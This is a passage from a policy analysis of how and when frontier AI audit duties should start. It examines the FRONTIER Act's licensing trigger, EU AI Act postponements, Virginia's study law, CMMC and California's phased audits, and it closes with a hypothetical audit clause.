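For the IVO assessment, by contrast, Section 5 starts the one-year clock when the Under Secretary "first licenses an IVO with capacity to accept an engagement". If the Under Secretary licensed one on the day the rules came out, very large developers would have to hire an IVO about 18 months after enactment. The bill sets no fallback date, so any delay in licensing would delay the duty, and if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin. That could happen if nobody applied, if no applicant could meet the "ensure" requirement, or if an Under Secretary opposed to the scheme left applications undecided.

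The deadline could also arrive before there are enough assessors. A single licensed IVO would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if it had room for only one client. The other developers would have that year to find an assessor, and the bill does not extend the deadline if too few assessors are licensed by then.

### Reactions and the capacity of the new office

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which fits its earlier hope that similar state laws would lead to a national standard. AVERI, a nonprofit that researches frontier AI audits, also welcomed it. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had been concerned about the June draft but called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Purser praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Public Knowledge, a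 consumer advocacy group, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its effect on state laws, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has argued that the design stays flexible. The bill's text supports this for IVOs, which could use different methods and would have to keep them current. But two IVOs could reach different verdicts on similar companies while following their approved plans. The office would have to decide how much of that variation to allow, and strict minimum requirements would bring back the risk of lock-in.

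Other supporters of regulation objected to what the sponsors had removed. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the override of state laws and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill lets any member of the public report a serious incident but does not protect the job of an employee who does so. The bill also lets auditors interview staff, but an engineer who fears dismissal may not tell them that the tested model was changed before release.

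The new office may also struggle to do its work on time. It would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, each open to public comment, while hiring its first staff. New York City's consumer department started enforcing its bias audit law six months late, after two rounds of comments on a much simpler method. The federal office would also have to review incident reports, judge applicants' technical plans, settle disputes over redactions and watch for obsolete methods.

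The June draft addressed this problem more directly by authorising $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and letting it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act includes neither provision, and the only fee it creates would pay for the register of large developers. Congress could fund the office separately, but if it does not, the assessment duty might be delayed because the office is too small to issue licences.

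### Proposals from Anthropic and Dario Amodei

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators could therefore start work before a government office was ready to approve them, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's most likely cause of delay. But the government would lose its simplest way to exclude a careless evaluator or force one to abandon an obsolete test. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

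In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators placed inside AI companies. These checks are closer to the work METR and Apollo Research already do than to a compliance audit. Evaluators inside a company would need a clear right of access to avoid a dispute over scope like the one at OpenAI.

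David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was criticizing the whole plan, but the charge raises two questions about audits. One is whether their cost would shut out smaller rivals, which it probably would not under the FRONTIER Act. Three annual audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a level 2 audit, would equal 0.3 percent of the $1 billion in spending that classifies a developer as large.

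Sacks has a better case on the question of whose methods would become the norm. The FRONTIER Act requires each framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches, including those of industry. In a field with so few companies, the practices of the largest could easily become the accepted ones. IVOs must be independent of the industry, which offers some protection, but compliance auditors need only avoid financial interests in their clients and fees that depend on results.

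### What would happen to the Illinois audit

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. Illinois could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption, and the summary makes it fairly clear that the sponsors intend to override these laws.

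The ban would take effect on enactment, up to a year before the federal audit duty began. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Illinois audit duty that starts on 1 January 2028 would never apply, and developers would not have to hire a federal auditor until July 2028. If the bill became law in the spring of 2028, it would remove the legal basis for Illinois audits already under way without providing for their completion. A clause keeping state audit duties in force until the federal one began would close this gap.

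The ban would also block audit requirements like those in New York's S. 10373 and California's proposed Assure Act. California's new registry would probably survive, because it regulates auditors, not developers. The LessWrong post calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal audit but left the ban in place, developers would face no audit duty.

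The bill has made little progress. The U.S. House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and the bill's record showed no further action by 9 September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

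On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update could change any of the July provisions. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. The Illinois audit duty will begin a year later unless the new Congress acts first.

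## Ways to defer an audit duty

The FRONTIER Act would not require an adequacy assessment until the government licenses an assessor, and the bill sets no date on which the duty would begin without one. Lawmakers have other ways to defer a duty, which differ mainly in who controls when it starts.

A sunrise clause delays the date on which an enacted duty becomes binding, as Illinois did when it set its audits for 2028. Lawmakers can add a trigger condition, which delays the duty until a specified event occurs, such as the publication of a standard. They can also add a long-stop date, when the duty binds even if that event has not occurred. A pilot gives auditors and companies a limited period to practise with lighter consequences.

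### The EU's late standards

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, largely because the technical standards for meeting them were late. These duties are not frontier audits, and the postponement left the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models in place. But EU legislators had to decide what to do about a legal duty when the standards are not ready, which is the question the trade groups raised in Illinois.

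A company that follows a standard approved by the European Commission is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The first deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, when many of the duties were due to begin.

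The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have replaced the start dates with a period of six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, that began once the Commission decided companies had enough support to comply. The proposal also set two long-stop dates to limit the delay.

| | High-risk uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
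|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposed wait after the Commission's decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Proposed long-stop date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Decision needed by this date to bring the start forward | Before 2 June 2027 | Before 2 August 2027 |
| Start date finally adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission could have based its decision on standards, its own guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules it can adopt itself. A slow standards committee alone therefore could not have delayed the duties. But the proposal's explanation of the trigger did not define how much support was enough. The research firm Visionary Analytics warned a parliamentary committee in a study that a trigger could create uncertainty unless its criteria were transparent and predictable, according to *EU Digital Omnibus proposes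 key AI Act GDPR reforms*, a blog post by the certification company Nemko Digital.

Business groups agreed on a delay but not on what should end it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarised their positions for the European Parliament. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe wanted the two long-stop dates to become fixed start dates. It argued that the proposal needed refinement to give businesses "genuine legal certainty" (CCIA Europe, 2026). In Illinois, CCIA had called a duty with a fixed date premature. Its position in Europe suggests that once companies expect a duty, they may prefer a known date to one that depends on an official's view of readiness.

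Legislators chose fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees backed them by 101 votes to 9, for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament then backed them by 569 votes to 45, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Ireland also called fixed extensions essential in comments circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026).

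The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and the national authorities that member states had to set up. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

### Who objected, and who caused the delay

In July 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, 43 associations urged it not to "stop the clock", according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The EU's two data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked legislators to keep the original timeline for some duties, such as transparency, because AI was changing quickly. They also questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU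 Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The most serious charge was that companies had helped cause the delay they were asking for. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports complaints that the companies seeking a pause were mainly responsible for slowing work on the standards. Its source is the July 2025 letter, which BEUC signed, so this is an accusation by opponents of the delay, not an independent finding. The accusation is plausible because companies help write the standards. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive that process is.

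Governments also caused some of the delay. An independent assessor can work under the AI Act only after a national authority has approved it, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of assessors, told Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function until member states had named them. A trigger based on the number of approved assessors would therefore have let slow governments postpone the duties.

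The approaching deadline sped up work on the standards. In October 2025, before the Commission proposed any delay, the standards bodies announced that, as an exceptional measure, they could publish a draft that passed its public consultation without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This supports the claim that a mandate produces standards, but it also meant publishing first editions without answering known objections.

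The first standard written to support the Act appeared in July 2026, the month the postponement became law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its own work. Companies could rely on it from 14 October, after the Commission approved it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A cybersecurity standard was still at the consultation stage in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its publication date. If legislators had kept the original date, companies would have had one relevant standard within three months and waited longer for the others.

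### What the postponement changed besides the date

If the standards are still late in December 2027, the duties for high-risk uses will still apply unless legislators postpone them again. The original date was also fixed, but legislators replaced it through a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply. BEUC had asked legislators to make any extension unconditional and non-renewable, but a later majority can repeal such terms even if they are written into law.

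The delay also let more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Under the AI Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years. A frontier audit clause could create a similar gap if it exempted models released before the start date, because companies may keep using a dangerous model long after its release.

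Postponement also gave companies a chance to seek changes to the duties themselves. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade group, wanted legislators to pass the delay quickly and then review what it saw as the Act's structural flaws. The package already changed some rules on outside assessment. BSI (2026), a company that assesses products, pointed out that the package removed references to checking the training and testing data of AI in some regulated products.

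To increase the supply of assessors, one provision lets organisations that already assess products such as medical devices also assess high-risk AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 2026. The period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so it mainly helps companies that want an early assessment. To continue after that, organisations must apply for approval under the AI Act.

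### Studying the question first

Virginia's lawmakers ordered a study in 2026 but created no audit duty. They passed identical bills in the two chambers, SB 384 and HB 797, as BillTrack50 notes. The original SB 384 would have let independent verification organizations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). On 4 February, the Senate finance committee replaced that text with a study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026).

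The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state should develop a framework for these organisations. The commission had to consider the risks of AI, whether anyone could measure them, existing standards and test methods, practice in other states, and the cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to examine whether a licence was feasible and which agency could run it.

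These are sensible questions, and they cover most of what CCIA wanted Illinois to find out before requiring audits. But the act doesn't require legislators to do anything with the answers. The questions are also about organisations that would verify AI, not whether developers should have to hire them, so even a favourable report wouldn't settle the main decision.

CCIA cited Virginia and Connecticut, which both chose to study the matter first, as examples of caution. The advocacy group Fathom (2026), which promotes verification organisations, celebrated the Virginia law as a step towards them. Both could be right, since a study commits nobody to either outcome. A study is most useful when the legislature has already set a deadline for acting on the findings, but the Virginia act sets a date only for the report.

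### Voluntary checks and missing evaluators

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would start with voluntary participation and make its requirements mandatory once they had been shown to work. Participants would gain experience before anyone faced a penalty. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that voluntary reviews can produce real criticism, and a body that collected such reviews could compare methods across companies.

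The difficulty is deciding when the methods have been shown to work. A method could work with volunteers but fail with a reluctant developer. Developers could also delay the mandatory stage by declining to take part or by limiting access, which would leave the body with little evidence. A public authority could reduce developers' power to delay if it made the decision itself and had to do so by a set date.

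Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. The commitment does not apply if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early for suitable evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

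This exception addresses the complaint that a law might require the impossible, but it is easy to abuse because the developer runs the search. A company could offer three weeks of work with poor access and a low fee, receive no acceptable applications, and go ahead with its own tests. The Commission can question this afterwards, but by then the model may be in use. The exception would be harder to abuse if a regulator had to approve the search, or if the developer had to publish its terms and its reasons for rejecting each applicant. Each model's exception should also expire, so that the developer has to keep looking after release.

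### Starting with the largest companies

California's privacy agency is phasing in a duty to audit cybersecurity, with fixed deadlines that don't require an official to decide that auditors are ready. Its regulations took effect in January 2026 and apply to companies whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk. Those with more than $100 million in annual revenue must complete their first audit by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030.

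The regulations also avoid a problem in the Illinois Act by requiring the auditor to follow procedures and standards accepted in the auditing profession and giving examples of the bodies that issue them, including the AICPA and the International Organization for Standardization. That wording would have shown developers in Illinois which general rules their auditors could follow, though it would not have supplied a test for bioweapon risks. California is less strict about independence, since a company may use its own internal auditor if that person is free from the influence of the staff responsible for security.

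Phasing in the duty by company size, largest first, lets auditors learn on companies that can absorb mistakes. The later groups may never have to comply, as happened when regulators kept postponing audits of internal controls for small US companies until Congress exempted them. California reduced this risk by putting every date into the same regulation. Phasing by size is less useful for frontier AI because the Illinois revenue threshold already limits the duty to a few very large companies. A legislature could still use it to add smaller developers with equally capable models a year or two later, once auditors had some experience.

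### Counting the assessors

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive military information. It is a useful comparison because the department can count both the companies that need an assessment and the organisations licensed to assess them.

The US Department of Defense set security requirements for its contractors years before the date it set for outside assessments to begin. Contractors had to meet 110 published requirements by the end of 2017, but they vouched for their own compliance. The department began an early version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, suspended it the following year to simplify it, and issued the final programme rules in 2024. From 10 November 2025, it could make self-assessment a condition of new contracts. Under the rules, the next phase starts on 10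 November 2026, when many contracts would require a certificate from an outside assessor. Further phases follow in 2027 and 2028.

In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside certificate, which lasts three years. That implies roughly 25,500 assessments a year once the programme is fully running. If there were 100 assessment organisations, each would have to complete about 255 a year, or five a week. The number of organisations can't grow quickly, because each must pass a government security assessment before it can certify companies.

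The phases spread out the demand for assessments, but their timing does not depend on the supply of assessors. A contractor that can't find an assessor in time can lose the chance to bid for a contract that requires the certificate. The department has some discretion to soften this, for example by applying the requirement only when it extends a contract. Companies that fall slightly short can also receive a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix the remaining problems.

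A few well-funded teams could audit every large frontier AI developer, so the number of assessors matters much less than their expertise and independence. Assessors for the US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) check every contractor against the same published list, while a frontier auditor has to work from each developer's own promises. CMMC therefore does not show that frontier audits would face a backlog. But it suggests that a method can be settled years before an assessment programme is ready, so waiting for a standard would not by itself produce the people to apply it.

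### Who controls the start

| Design | Who decides that the duty can start | If the condition is never met | Can the audited companies delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a long-stop date (the Commission's 2025 proposal) | The European Commission | The duty starts on the long-stop date | Only until the long-stop date |
| Fixed later date (the EU law as adopted) | Legislators, in advance | There is no condition | Only by winning another postponement |
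| Study first (Virginia) | Legislators, after a report | No duty exists | Yes, by persuading legislators not to act |
| Voluntary first (Hassabis) | Whoever judges that the methods work | The checks stay voluntary | Yes, by staying out or limiting access |
| Exception for missing evaluators (Code of Practice) | The developer, subject to later questions from the Commission | The developer relies on its own tests | Yes, by offering terms that evaluators will refuse |
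| Phasing by size (California) | The privacy agency, in advance | There is no condition | Only by staying small or changing the regulation |
| Phasing with licensed assessors (CMMC) | The Defense Department | Companies without a certificate may lose contracts | Only by persuading the department to change its rules |

Under CMMC, a defence contractor that can't find an assessor may lose business, so it has a reason to book early and pay enough. The Code of Practice lets an AI developer that can't find an evaluator release its model anyway, so the risk from the shortage falls on the people exposed to the model. CMMC's stricter rule suits frontier AI better, because the few developers above the Illinois threshold can afford to help create the supply of evaluators they need. That rule would be unfair to a developer that had made a serious offer and still found nobody, so a regulator should be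 able to grant a short extension.

### A worked clause for a frontier audit

The clause below is a hypothetical one for a state that has no audit duty yet. It covers only compliance, not the adequacy of safeguards. Suppose the legislature enacts it on 1 July 2027.

1. **Duty.** Every large frontier developer shall hire an independent auditor each year to determine whether it followed its published framework.
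2. **Trigger.** The duty begins six months after the agency publishes a decision that an audit guide is available and that at least three qualified, independent teams have room for a client. The agency shall consider the question every six months and may write the guide itself.
3. **Long-stop date.** The duty begins on 1 January 2029 at the latest. If there is no guide in force, the auditor shall follow a recognised general assurance standard and list every promise that was too vague to check.
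4. **Pilot year.** In the first year, the auditor shall send the full report only to the developer and the agency. The agency shall not penalise a breach that the developer discloses and corrects, but may penalise concealment or obstruction. The auditor shall report any imminent danger at once.
5. **Revision.** The agency shall publish what it learned about audit methods within three months of the pilot's end and revise the guide. Each edition of the guide expires after two years.

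The trigger could only bring the duty forward, and only if the agency made its decision before 1 July 2028. Developers could criticise a draft guide but could not stop the agency from issuing one. If the duty began on the long-stop date, the pilot would cover 2029, and the first public reports would come from the 2030 audits.

Suppose an auditor finds during the pilot that a developer ran its promised bioweapon test on one version of a model and then released a slightly different one. The developer argues that the change was too small to matter, and another company's auditor has accepted the same argument. The agency can see both reports, so it can define in the revised guide which changes require a new test. The developer can fix its release process before the next audit, when the same breach would become public and could lead to a penalty.

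People who want to wait would object most strongly to the long-stop date, which would eventually impose a duty even without standards. NetChoice wanted no duty until standards existed. The general assurance standard is a weak substitute, since auditors of Europe's online platforms followed one and still produced inconsistent work. Critics could also expect an agency under political pressure to declare a thin guide ready. Auditors used to the pilot guide could ask the agency to renew it every two years with few changes, which would lock it in.

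The clause addresses some of these complaints by limiting the audit to promises specific enough to check and by imposing no penalties in the first year. It does not address the complaint about cost, because a pilot audit would take as much work as any other.

Supporters of early audits would object to the delay, because under the long-stop date the public would see no report until 2030, and models may be far more capable by then. The confidential year would also exclude independent researchers like those who exposed the faults in the European platform audits. The agency could publish each auditor's methods and sampling during the pilot and withhold only the findings, but with so few developers, readers might guess which company a description referred to.

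They could also ask why the clause needs a trigger, since EU legislators dropped theirs to provide certainty. A trigger is worthwhile only if the agency is likely to use it early. If the agency has few staff or doesn't want to act, a fixed date in 2028 would be simpler and would probably start the audits sooner. Illinois already has such a date, so it would gain nothing from the trigger. It could still adopt the scheduled revision.

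Both sides have reason to doubt that the long-stop date would hold. A developer that remembers the EU's postponement may delay preparing and then argue in late 2028 that the industry isn't ready. The agency could weaken that argument by running a voluntary trial with one or two developers before the deadline. This would give legislators evidence from real audits when they decide whether anyone needs more time.
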